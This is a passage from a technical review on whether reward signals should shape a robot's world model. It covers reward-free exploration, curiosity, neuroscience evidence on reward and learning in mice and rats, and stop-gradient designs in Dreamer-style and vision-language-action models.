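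The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of a network from partway through training) also matters. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) studied robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. In simulation, the average success rate often kept rising late in training, while the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts from the same starting point had begun to fall. The policies were becoming more reliable in easy situations and losing their occasional successes in hard ones. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest average success rate would therefore tend to pick a narrower policy.

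Sun and colleagues then trained two world models for a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Both models used the same demonstrations, plus 200 attempts by either an early checkpoint of the policy or the final one. The encoder's weights stayed fixed, and the models learned to predict images without any reward loss. The model trained on the early checkpoint's data predicted better, scoring 27.9 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy against 26.8, or roughly a fifth less squared error. So the policy that collects the data can affect a world model even when there is no reward gradient. Here the early checkpoint also had the higher average success rate, so choosing by success would have done no harm. The risk arises in cases like the simulations, where a higher success rate did not go with better predictions.

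### Exploring before there is a reward

Developers can collect data with several policies instead of one. *From Word to World* (2025) reports on a language model trained to simulate text environments. When its training data came from a mixture of agents instead of GPT-4o alone, its score for consistency with the real environment rose from 0.49 to 0.81 on the behaviour of a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini. But if all the agents pursue the same goal, they may all neglect the same parts of the environment.

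A more thorough remedy is to collect the data before choosing a reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theoretical results, gives the example of a regulator who must check a deployed system against several safety criteria after the data has been collected. Data gathered in pursuit of one reward might contain little information about the others.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much experience such exploration needs in an idealised world with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. For each state and step, the agent gives itself an artificial reward for reaching that state at that step, and uses a standard algorithm to learn how to get there. It then collects data by choosing at random among the learned policies. Afterwards it can compute a policy within ε of the best possible for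 any reward function, without collecting more data.

When the reward is known in advance, learning takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² in the worst case, and their algorithm comes close to this apart from its dependence on H. Preparing for any reward can therefore take about S times as many episodes, or about a thousand times as many in a world with a thousand states. A real home has far more states, but many of them are similar, and a neural network can exploit the similarity.

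The guarantee also leaves out states that the agent could hardly ever reach under any policy. The proof works without them because every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a very unlikely state barely changes the expected total. This is less reassuring if the agent is a robot that might start a fire. On a scale from 0 to 1 that has to include a house fire, a chipped glass has almost no effect on the total, and the designers would need a much smaller ε, and so much more data, to account for both.

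Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built a practical version called Plan2Explore on top of Dreamer. Alongside the world model they trained five small networks, each of which predicts the next image code from the latent state z and an action a. Where the networks disagree, the agent has something to learn. The exploration reward is the variance of their predictions μₖ around the mean μ̄, with K = 5:

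D(z, a) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ(z, a) − μ̄(z, a))²

An actor trains inside the world model to find action sequences that lead to high disagreement between predictions. The agent carries out these actions, adds the results to its buffer and retrains all the networks. As the networks train on more of the same data, their predictions converge and the reward for returning to those situations shrinks. When the researchers later specify a task, they label the stored experience with rewards and train a reward head, a new actor and a new critic inside the finished model.

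Sekar and colleagues compared Plan2Explore's model with that of an ordinary Dreamer agent, which had collected data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. When they tested each model on running backward and flipping in both directions, Dreamer's did no better than one built from random exploration, while Plan2Explore's did well on all of these tasks. Dreamer's model had received reward gradients as well as narrow data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Measuring their separate effects would require an experiment that removes one at a time.

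Exploration without a task can be wasteful. When Chen and colleagues trained agents only on exploration data, the agents did much worse than task-trained ones on two hard tasks: making a four-legged robot run, and picking up and placing an object. Much of the data was irrelevant to the task. Rewarding the agent equally for the task and for exploration improved performance on the running task, though the best balance varied by task.

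Even a little exploration would help the household robot. If it spent 100 of its 1,000 steps exploring, half in each room, and split the remaining 900 as before, it would make 59 tries in the bedroom. The standard error there would fall from 0.16 to about 0.065, or from ten times the other room's to four times. The family would lose up to a tenth of the robot's working time, and the robot might break a few glasses.

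### Whether curiosity is neutral

Plan2Explore replaces the task reward with curiosity, but curiosity also determines what data the model trains on. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, treat curiosity as a family of mechanisms that steer a learner towards the niches where it can make the most progress. A curious robot might spend a week in a cluttered garage and a minute in an empty hallway, so its world model would train on far more data from the garage.

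Some forms of curiosity lead an agent to collect unhelpful experience. Meinert and colleagues discuss agents that seek out whatever they predict worst. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can't predict the next image. A reward for learning progress avoids this problem, since the agent never gets better at predicting static. A reward for disagreement should avoid it too, because with enough data all five networks predict the same average image.

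Curiosity can make a world model strictly reward-agnostic, but only with respect to the task reward and only while that reward doesn't affect what the agent does. The data still isn't neutral, but curiosity is a much safer influence than a reward for clean glasses. The pull of disagreement weakens as the model improves and shifts to wherever the model is weakest, whereas a clean glass earns the same point on day one thousand as on day one. Once the robot's behaviour depends on both, as in the mixed scheme that Chen and colleagues tested, the model is no longer strictly reward-agnostic, though the task reward shapes its data less than it otherwise would.

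Curiosity also doesn't determine which of the things an agent sees are worth representing. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion called representational empowerment, which is high when an agent can reliably reach many different future representations by editing its current one. By this criterion, a concept such as grip firmness would be worth representing if it expanded what the robot could go on to model and plan, even if it resolved little uncertainty about the world.

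Dai and colleagues tested the idea on 70 people who had to discover how a set of flasks affected one another. Participants could observe the flasks in coarse, medium or fine detail, and finer observations were noisier. They chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and chose medium more often as they gained experience. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than information gain did. In simulations, agents that used representational empowerment to choose their level of detail transferred more of what they had learned to new tasks.

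The way Dai and colleagues measure representations creates a difficulty for a reward-agnostic model. Two representations can differ without any practical consequence, so they compare them by the goals an agent can achieve with each, and someone has to supply those goals. If the robot's list contains only clean glasses and dry pans, a model judged by this criterion will keep information about grip firmness and may discard everything about toddlers. A broad list would reduce this bias, but it would have to include goals that nobody has yet rewarded.

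### Exploring while at work

Reward-free exploration fits the first stage of the two-step recipe, but it is much less clear whether a robot that already has a job can keep exploring this way. Meinert and colleagues address this question in the seventh of ten properties they want in agents that learn throughout their lives. Such an agent should acquire reusable knowledge without relying on the task reward that later makes that knowledge useful, then apply it when it becomes relevant in the same uninterrupted life.

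Their standard is looser than strict agnosticism because they judge independence separately for each piece of knowledge. A robot that earns points for glasses can learn about stairs independently of reward as long as no reward has yet depended on stairs. The reward for glasses may still determine how often the robot passes the stairs. This looser independence is probably the most a working robot can achieve, and it would preserve much of the value of a reusable model.

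Even by this looser standard, Meinert and colleagues find little direct evidence. Most studies, including Plan2Explore and the theory of Jin and colleagues, have a reward-free phase followed by an announced switch to a rewarded one. Nobody would announce to a robot in a home when to stop exploring and start pursuing reward. Dreamer is only partial evidence because reward prediction helps to shape its latent state. Continual-Dreamer comes closer by combining curiosity, task reward and selective replay over a sequence of tasks, but its tests were finite, were divided into episodes, and didn't measure whether knowledge gained independently of reward helped later.

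Meinert and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether one continuing agent can keep learning independently of reward, retain what it learns with limited resources, and use that knowledge when it starts to matter. They describe their paper as opinionated and selective, so they may have missed a relevant experiment. They explain that a convincing experiment would compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that lacked the earlier experience. For the household robot, two identical robots could wash dishes for a year, only one of them in a house with stairs. If their owners then began rewarding both for keeping a toddler away from a staircase, the robot that had lived with stairs should learn the job sooner.

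## What brains show about predictive learning under constant reward

Animals have to keep learning about the world while they work for reward. A mouse does this all its life as it seeks food and water and avoids danger. Neuroscientists can measure how reward affects its brain.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory and navigation) and the striatum (which helps evaluate actions). The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs built-in reactions and sends the learning subsystem its rewards and other training signals. Byrnes suggests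 that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for burying nuts.

The steering subsystem can't directly read what the learning subsystem has learned. Genes can't specify which neurons in the visual cortex will come to represent a bird, because the cortex hasn't learned about birds yet. So a mouse has a second, innate visual system that detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the mouse run. A household robot built this way would have a fixed detector for clean glasses, separate from its encoder, so changes in its latent state couldn't alter what earned a point.

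The learning subsystem contains both beliefs and values, so the boundary between the subsystems doesn't separate them. Byrnes proposes that errors in predicting sensory input train the world model, while reward trains the estimate of how good a plan is and the choice of what to think about next. A hungry person can decide to think about lunch but can't decide to see a sandwich on an empty table. In his account, though, the cortex is both world model and actor, so both kinds of training affect it. Byrnes also thinks innate drives make babies attend to faces and speech, which would influence what their world models learn from.

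An essay on the theory in Asterisk magazine cites a 2023 finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. The essay describes the theory's details as far from validated. Testing whether reward influences beliefs would also require comparing animals that learn with and without reward, since cell types can't settle that question.

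### Mouse vision with and without reward

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025) made this comparison in the visual cortex. Mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors with natural textures, such as leaves or circles, on the walls. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of two corridors. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but was not thirsty and got no water. A third group saw only striped gratings. The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time, before and after training.

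They measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activity in each corridor. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. The researchers also looked for neurons whose activity anticipated the water. In the table, P is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect.

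| Group | More selective neurons in medial visual areas? | More reward-predicting neurons in anterior visual areas? |
|---|---|---|
| Textures with water | Yes (P = 0.007) | Yes (P = 0.007) |
| Textures without water | Yes (P = 0.0003) | No (P = 0.71) |
| Gratings without water | No (P = 0.32) | Not compared |

The similarity also held for finer distinctions. The researchers introduced a second leaf texture that never brought water, and the thirsty mice eventually stopped licking when they saw it. These mice now had more neurons in their medial visual areas that distinguished the two leaf textures than untrained mice did. The same was true of the unrewarded mice, although they had never received a reward for either texture.

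The reward-predicting neurons behaved much like a reward head. They became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick, and their activity dropped when water arrived. They also stopped responding to the second leaf texture once the mice had learned that it brought no water. The medial neurons' activity didn't vary with the mouse's decision to lick.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded experience was useful. Eleven mice spent ten days running through the textured corridors without reward, seven did the same with gratings, and five had no pretraining. On the first day that the mice had to lick for water, the texture group told the corridors apart better than the group without pretraining (P = 0.006) and the gratings group (P = 0.03). By the fifth day of training, all three groups did well. The early advantage supports the two-step recipe, at least for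 a simple visual task.

The design also largely prevented reward from acting through the data route. The corridors moved at a constant speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, and the analysis left out the periods when mice stopped to drink. Both groups therefore had similar visual experience, and reward added little to the medial areas. The experiment doesn't show how much the data route would matter for a mouse that could choose where to go.

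The result doesn't rule out a modest direct effect of reward. The main analysis covered only four rewarded mice and nine unrewarded ones. It compared each group with its own earlier recordings, and two groups can both change significantly but by different amounts. The researchers also measured how neurons responded to images, not what the mice expected to see next, so the experiment can detect changes in allocation but not distortion in the mice's predictions.

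*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that a model trained by self-supervised learning matched the responses of the mouse visual system better than the other models it compared. But a network trained with a different learning rule can produce similar responses, so the match is only indirect evidence that the cortex learns by self-supervision.

### Dopamine and the territory of a sound

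Other experiments show that reward signals directly affect the cortex. Many involve dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain's ventral tegmental area (VTA) release when an animal gets an unexpected reward. The release resembles a critic's training error, which is positive when an outcome is better than expected. Researchers can roughly imitate an unexpected reward by stimulating the VTA.

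*Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs* recounts that repeatedly pairing a tone with stimulation of the ventral tegmental area (VTA) reorganises a rat's auditory cortex so that more of it is tuned to that tone. In an experiment published in 2001, seven rats heard 9 kHz tones shortly before VTA stimulation in 20 daily two-hour sessions. Afterwards, the region tuned to frequencies around 9 kHz made up 33.4% of the primary auditory cortex, compared with 23.4% in untrained rats. The primary auditory cortex as a whole hadn't grown, and the regions tuned to neighbouring frequencies had shrunk.

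This closely resembles allocation in a latent state of fixed size. It doesn't show distortion, because a larger territory for a tone isn't a false prediction about when the tone will play. The rats' behaviour can't easily explain the change, since the experimenters decided when each tone played. Four rats that heard the tones without stimulation showed no significant change, and neither did three given dopamine-blocking drugs before each pairing session.

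Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. The rats had earlier pressed a bar to receive the stimulation, so they had reason to notice a tone that predicted it. When one tone came before the stimulation and another came after it, the cortical area responding to the first tone grew and the area responding to the second shrank. Attention to useful cues could produce this pattern, but so could a learning rule that strengthens responses to whatever precedes a reward. *Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition* cites evidence that pairing an image with reward can cause visual learning without attention, so attention may not be necessary.

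Dopamine might also act as a gate, controlling how much the cortex learns at a given moment while the sound determines what it learns. In a related mechanism, adenosine released in response to sound appears to limit learning in the adult auditory cortex. *Sound-evoked adenosine release in cooperation with neuromodulatory circuits permits auditory cortical plasticity* reports that this release fell by 58.5% when researchers paired noise with stimulation of the nucleus basalis. The nucleus basalis supplies the cortex with acetylcholine, not dopamine, so the finding makes gating plausible but doesn't show that dopamine works the same way.

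A gate can cause either allocation or distortion, depending on when it opens. If it opens for a tone whatever happens next, the brain learns more about that tone, as if it had heard the tone more often. But suppose an animal is estimating the probability p̂ that food follows a cue, and the gate triples the size of each update when food arrives. If food actually arrives half the time, the estimate settles where upward and downward updates balance:

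0.5 × 3 × (1 − p̂) = 0.5 × 1 × p̂

The solution is p̂ = 0.75, the same overestimate the robot made about its tall stack of glasses when trained with an optimistic objective. So a reward signal that only changes the speed of learning can still make beliefs too optimistic. The tone experiment couldn't reveal this bias, because stimulation followed every paired tone.

### Maps that follow the reward

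Place cells in the hippocampus are neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location, and these locations cluster near rewards. *A Dedicated Population for Reward Coding in the Hippocampus* (Gauthier and Tank, 2018) also reports a set of cells that were active near a hidden reward and shifted their activity when it moved. The same cells were active near the reward in a different environment, even though the rest of the hippocampal map had changed. Behavior that anticipated the reward, such as slowing down, couldn't explain the cells' activity.

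Reward affects the map well beyond its own location. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, recorded from 11 mice running along a 450 cm virtual track with a hidden reward zone. When the researchers moved the zone, some place cells moved with it, keeping the same distance from the reward. These cells made up 13.7% of place cells at the first move and 19.4% at the last, eleven days later. The researchers could use their activity to estimate a mouse's position relative to the reward anywhere from about 105 cm before the zone to 153 cm after its start. About 21% of place cells kept their positions on the track, so the mice still had a spatial map.

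These changes look like allocation, because the mice devoted more neurons to their position relative to reward while still representing their actual position. The mice ran the full length of the track on every lap, so differences in where they went can't explain the changes. They slowed down and licked as they approached the reward, which could influence the recordings. But the cells often changed before the mice adjusted their behaviour to the new reward location, so behaviour probably isn't the whole explanation.

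The effect of reward also depends on how familiar the place is. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* (Qian, Li and Magee, 2025) reports that in a familiar environment, about as many place cells tracked position in space as tracked position relative to a goal. In a new environment, most tracked position relative to the goal. If a robot's world model worked this way, reward would influence it most in a new home, when the robot knew least about its surroundings.

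*Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus* reports that the share of hippocampal neurons tuned to reward fell over several weeks of experience. Individual reward cells became tuned instead to the animal's choice and its approach to the reward. This is compatible with the growth that Sosa and colleagues found, because they counted cells active at any fixed distance from the reward, including long before or after it.

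Part of this evidence has a simpler explanation. The water reward is also something a mouse can see, taste and predict, so even a purely predictive learner would have reason to represent where it appears. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) models place cells as clustering near reward because they receive inputs from neurons that fire just before and just after it. A map built from such inputs could contain more detail around the water without any separate reward-based training. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing water with an event that is just as noticeable but has no value to the mouse.

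### Dopamine and links between neutral events

The evidence from sound and place rests on the assumption that dopamine and reward are closely connected. But dopamine also helps animals learn that one neutral event follows another, which is what a world model has to learn. Researchers study this with sensory preconditioning, in which a rat first experiences cue C followed by cue X, with no reward. Later it learns that X brings sugar pellets. If it then looks for pellets when C comes on alone, it must have learned the link from C to X. *Preconditioned cues have no value* argues that this response depends on a map of events, because C has no stored value.

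In a 2017 experiment, rats first learned that one cue, A, predicted another, X. When A and a third cue, C, then appeared together before X, the rats learned little about C because A already made X predictable. But in 18 rats, the researchers briefly stimulated dopamine neurons as X began, and these rats did learn to associate C with X. In a later test, they searched for food more often after C than after a comparison cue (P = 0.006), whereas 19 control rats showed no such difference. Some of the stimulated rats then developed an aversion to the food pellets and afterward responded less to C, so they had evidently learned to expect those pellets rather than just something good.

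The researchers also silenced dopamine neurons in 17 other rats for 2.5 seconds around the change from one neutral cue to the next. This weakened the link the rats learned between the two cues, compared with a pair they had learned without interference. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) found that blocking dopamine receptors with drugs also weakened rats' learning of neutral pairs. They tested the link with a mild foot shock instead of food, so the effect didn't depend on the rats wanting a reward.

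These interventions don't show whether dopamine carries the prediction error, permits learning or directs attention. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned pairs of neutral cues. The signal behaved like a prediction error and could be separated from the cues' novelty and intensity. Dopamine at the same sites later signaled ordinary reward prediction errors. Together with the interventions, these recordings make a general prediction error more likely than attention alone, although recordings can't prove that a signal causes learning.

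Some of this apparent evidence against Byrnes's division may therefore support it. If dopamine carries errors about neutral events as well as about reward, its presence in the world model doesn't mean that reward is training the world model. This possibility also limits what we can conclude from the experiments on mouse vision, because mice that received no water may still have used dopamine to learn about the corridors.

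A shared signal could still let reward affect beliefs. In the 2017 experiment, researchers used dopamine stimulation designed to resemble the brain's response to reward, and rats learned a link they would otherwise have ignored. An unexpected treat might also make rats learn links between neutral events that happen around it. The link in this experiment was real, since X always followed C, so the stimulation again affected the allocation of learning, and the rats learned more without learning anything false. Testing for distortion would require a link that holds only some of the time, with dopamine stimulation favouring one outcome.

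### What carries over to an engineered system

The results from mouse vision suggest that a robot could learn much of what it needs from prediction alone, and that reward predictions can develop alongside a world model without reorganising all of it. But the evidence from sound and place cells makes the brain a poor example of a world model kept entirely free of reward's influence, so a designer who insists on that is setting a stricter standard than brains seem to meet.

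Engineers don't have to copy the brain's reward-related maps to get good behaviour. *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps* (2026) tested an artificial navigator whose place cells could shift in response to reward. The effect was weak and didn't substantially improve behaviour, possibly because of the simulation's settings. This navigator would have behaved about as well with reward kept out of its map.

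The lack of clear distortion in these experiments offers limited reassurance, because they weren't designed to test whether animals overestimate the chance of outcomes they want. They mostly measured neural tuning or whether an animal had learned an association. They also lasted days or weeks and involved textures, tones and tracks. An AGI would have to form beliefs over months or years about much more complicated matters, such as whether its owner approves of a plan.

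The brain partly separates predictive learning from reward, but an artificial network won't necessarily do the same. In Dreamer, for example, the reward gradient reaches the encoder. Engineers do have finer control over reward signals than the brain does. VTA neurons project to many brain regions at once, whereas an engineer can stop a reward gradient at the boundary of the world model with a single line of code.

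## Stop-gradient designs: updating the world model while blocking reward's training signal

That line of code is a stop-gradient, which Dreamer already uses inside its world-model loss. Placing one after the encoder lets the household robot's reward head, critic and actor learn from the latent state without changing how the encoder produces it. The encoder and dynamics model keep learning from their prediction errors in each new home.

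### Where the block goes

*FineART* (2026), which introduces a dataset and a model for two-armed robots, formally defines the stop-gradient operation, sg. In the forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, sg(x) = x. In the backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the loss, ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0, so x counts as a constant.

Suppose the encoder multiplies a grease reading of 3 by a weight e = 0.5, which gives a latent state of 1.5. The reward head multiplies that by w = 2 and predicts a reward of 3. If the actual reward is 1, the squared error is 4. Its gradient is 6 for w and 24 for e, so training would change the encoder as well as the head. A stop-gradient around the latent state leaves the prediction, the error and the gradient for w unchanged, but reduces the gradient for e to 0.

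In a full agent, every network that learns from reward reads the detached copy:

```
z = encoder(image, memory)
world_loss  = prediction_loss(z, action, next_image)  # trains encoder and dynamics model

d = stop_gradient(z)                                  # same numbers, no path back
reward_loss = (reward_head(d) - reward)^2             # trains the reward head
critic_loss = (critic(d) - stop_gradient(target))^2   # trains the critic
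actor_loss  = -imagined_return(d, actor)              # update the actor's weights only
```

Detaching z in the last line protects the encoder but not the dynamics model, so the engineers must also exclude the dynamics model's weights from the actor's update, as DreamerV2 does. The continuation head needs the detached copy too.

A shared optimiser can also weaken the block. Many training programs limit the combined size of all the gradients in a step. When a surprising reward produces a large gradient in the reward head, this limit also shrinks the encoder's step. Using separate optimisers avoids this.

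### Blocking the actor, the reward head or the task itself

Standard Dreamer agents block only the actor's loss from training the world model. *CausalDreamer* (2026) similarly stops gradients from a head that learns to imitate recorded actions, but its reward head remains part of the world model. Blocking the actor's loss guards against distortion, but reward can still affect how the world model allocates its capacity.

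In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) pretrained a Dreamer agent with two actor–critic pairs, one for exploring and one for the task. During pretraining, task reward trained only a detached reward head and the task pair, and no gradients from their losses reached the world model or the exploring policy. They compared 24 exploration rewards this way. In simulated movement tasks where the agent sensed its own joints, many of the resulting agents matched one trained on the task. In Craftax, a survival game that the agent saw as images, the best reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. The task-trained agent also learned from different experience, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of blocking gradients alone.

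Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses a different barrier. Its world model is a transformer, a network that represents its input as a series of tokens and passes information between them through attention. After pretraining the world model on video, the researchers add agent tokens, which encode the current task and feed the reward and policy heads. The agent tokens can receive information from all the others, but no other token can receive information from them. Without this rule, the model could learn that a player told to mine diamonds tends to end up with diamonds, and predict diamonds whatever the player did.

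One-way attention stops information about the task from flowing forward into predictions. It doesn't stop gradients, which flow backward from the agent tokens to everything those tokens read. In the second phase of training, Hafner and colleagues fine-tune the world model on reward prediction and imitation together with video prediction, so both task losses can change its weights. In the third phase they freeze the transformer and train only the policy and value heads on imagined experience. (They found that training the whole transformer in this phase helped slightly but cost more computation.)

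| Design | Can the policy's loss change the world model? | Can the reward head's loss change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Dreamer | No | Yes |
| Detached heads, as in Keller and colleagues' pretraining | No | No |
| Dreamer 4, second phase | Yes | Yes |
| Dreamer 4, third phase | No | No |

One-way attention would keep the household robot's model from predicting clean glasses just because someone had asked for them, but a designer who wants a reward-agnostic model also needs the stop-gradient.

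### How much performance the block costs

From 2015, when an agent first learned Atari games from screen images, researchers usually trained the encoder and the policy together on reward. A few tried detaching the encoder, so that reward no longer trained it, and found that performance fell. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) were the first to train detached encoders that matched reward-trained ones across a wide range of environments.

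"Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning" (Stooke et al., 2021) trains an encoder to pick out, from the images in a training batch, the one that came a few steps after a given image. The policy learns from the encoder's output behind a stop-gradient, so reward doesn't train the encoder. This detached encoder did about as well as a reward-trained one, or better, in all six simulated control tasks and in five of eight Atari games. It did clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. In a laser-tag game where an untrained agent almost never scored, the reward-trained agent's score stayed at zero, while the detached encoder learned to represent opponents just from seeing them. These agents had no dynamics model, so the results concern only the encoder.

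*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance for a full world model. Its agent drove a simulated car and earned an average return of 371.4 when reconstruction, reward and continuation gradients all trained the world model. Detaching the reward and continuation heads reduced the return by 24%, to 280.8. Detaching reconstruction instead reduced it to −5.6. This agrees with the earlier DreamerV3 ablation by Hafner and colleagues. But the driving agent trained for only 40,000 steps in a single simulator. With more training, the encoder might have learned more of the information needed for driving from prediction alone.

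At a larger scale, training with reward barely changed the world model's predictions. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) reproduced Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters and pretrained it on 200 tasks. They then trained the dynamics model for another 30,000 steps, either with a reward head whose gradients reached it or without reward. They scored predicted video by how much it improved on repeating the last frame. The model with reward gradients scored 3.14 decibels and the model without reward scored 3.01. Hansen and Wang didn't consider the difference significant.

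That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to block reward, but it is weak evidence that reward gradients are harmless. Reward was introduced late in training, when the image encoder was already frozen. The measure also averages over whole images and all 200 tasks, so it could miss a change to one small object or a slight bias towards high-reward outcomes.

### Knowledge insulation in robot models

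Robot builders have adopted the same operation to protect what a network learned from the web. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies it to models that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. Such a model combines a large backbone, pretrained on images and text, with a small new network called the action expert. The robot learns by copying demonstrated movements, so the blocked signal comes from an action loss rather than a reward loss.

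The action expert reads the backbone through attention. A token's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value is what the reader takes from it. Driess and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the backbone's keys and values whenever the expert reads them. The expert's output is then

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

where V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the expert, and P_ab and P_aa are the weights the expert's tokens give them. Backbone tokens can't read the expert's tokens, so this design combines Dreamer 4's one-way attention with a block on gradients.

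The backbone still has to learn about movement, so it trains on a second version of the same actions, written as discrete tokens like words. Driess and colleagues think the block makes sense only with this extra training. Freezing the backbone outright led to scores as low as 0%. Insulation therefore replaces a disruptive training signal with a gentler one, but the backbone still depends on the task.

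In a test where robots put items into drawers in unfamiliar rooms, the same model followed instructions less well without the block. An older model, π0, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear tables about as well, but it also lacked the discrete actions and the web data. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Continuing to train on web data also preserved instruction-following, even without the block.

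The technique has since spread. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its use in a later model, π0.6, and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, presents it as a refinement for several kinds of robot model. These results come from imitation learning, so they don't establish what a reward loss would do to a robot that keeps learning after deployment. But Driess and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the action expert starting from random weights. A reward head added after a reward-free stage also starts from random weights, so its early gradients could disrupt a good world model before they carried any useful information about reward.

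### Details too small to encode

With the gradient blocked, more training of the heads can't make up for reward-relevant details that the encoder leaves out. Suppose the robot earns one point for shelving a sound glass and loses ten for shelving a cracked one, and 5% of glasses have a hairline crack. If the encoder ignores cracks, sound and cracked glasses produce the same latent state, and the reward head must give both the same prediction. Its best prediction is the average, 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Every cracked glass then causes a large error, but the stop-gradient keeps that error from reaching the encoder, the only network that could start representing cracks.

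Training an encoder on reconstruction does little to make it represent small details, such as a crack in a wall. In a 64 × 64 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, a crack might change 4 of the 4,096 pixels by 0.5 each. Leaving it out adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the squared error, while making the other 4,092 pixels too bright by 0.02 adds about 1.6. An encoder with limited capacity will therefore reduce its error more by getting the wall's brightness right than by representing the crack.

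Researchers have seen models fail to capture small objects. The video model Cosmos stopped reconstructing a ball after a few frames in an example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of physical understanding, although the ball was still visible in its input. The researchers speculate that the ball's size may be a cause. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Stooke and colleagues found that a poor detached encoder relied mainly on the paddle to tell images apart, while the reward-trained encoder focused near the ball.

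A model can miss something for reasons other than size. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict its own future codes in a scene with two balls. One ball bounced around on its own, and the other moved only when the agent pushed it. For pairs of images, they compared the distance between the codes with how far each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and −0.0008 for the ball the agent had to control. A more sensitive probe might have found the second ball's position in the code, but the planner couldn't steer that ball reliably because it chose actions by comparing distances between codes.

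### Whether better prediction targets can supply the detail

Defenders of blocking the reward gradient can reply that the encoder needs a better prediction task instead. Results in Breakout support this. When Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder on runs of consecutive frames and randomly shifted the images, it began to focus near the ball. Consecutive frames look almost identical apart from the ball, so the encoder had to track the ball to tell them apart. With these changes, an encoder pretrained without any reward gradient matched the reward-trained one. However, it had learned from the play of partly trained agents, so reward had still influenced its data.

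Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested agents on small objects by shrinking the important objects in five control tasks, including a ball reduced to a twelfth of its original size. Their agent replaces image reconstruction with a loss that makes the latent state match the encoder's summary of the image while keeping the features from duplicating one another. It greatly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks. Both agents also trained their world models on reward, so the experiment doesn't test detached heads. But DreamerV3's weaker results show that reward gradients don't guarantee that a model will represent a tiny object well.

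Keller and colleagues later used the R2-Dreamer loss with detached heads. Reconstruction generally worked better than either of the two alternatives they tried, in both the movement tasks and Craftax. A target that suits tiny objects may therefore do worse elsewhere, so a designer can't assume it is the better choice for every home.

Zhu and colleagues more directly added a head trained to recover the positions of important objects from the latent state. This greatly improved planning in fast-moving scenes where the original model had failed. But someone has to choose the objects. If the robot's designers choose glasses because glasses earn points, their choice steers the encoder towards reward even though no reward gradient reaches it. Training the head to recover the position of every object that a general-purpose detector finds would be more neutral, but the detector would probably miss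 a hairline crack.

*TaskSense* (2026) gives up neutrality by filtering each image for relevance to the task before encoding it. It argues that preserving the whole scene wastes capacity when the important objects are small, and that reward prediction alone is too weak a signal to train a visual encoder. Filtering may be the better choice for a robot with one permanent job, but if a robot might later be given a different job, such as watching a toddler, the filter could remove information that the new job requires.

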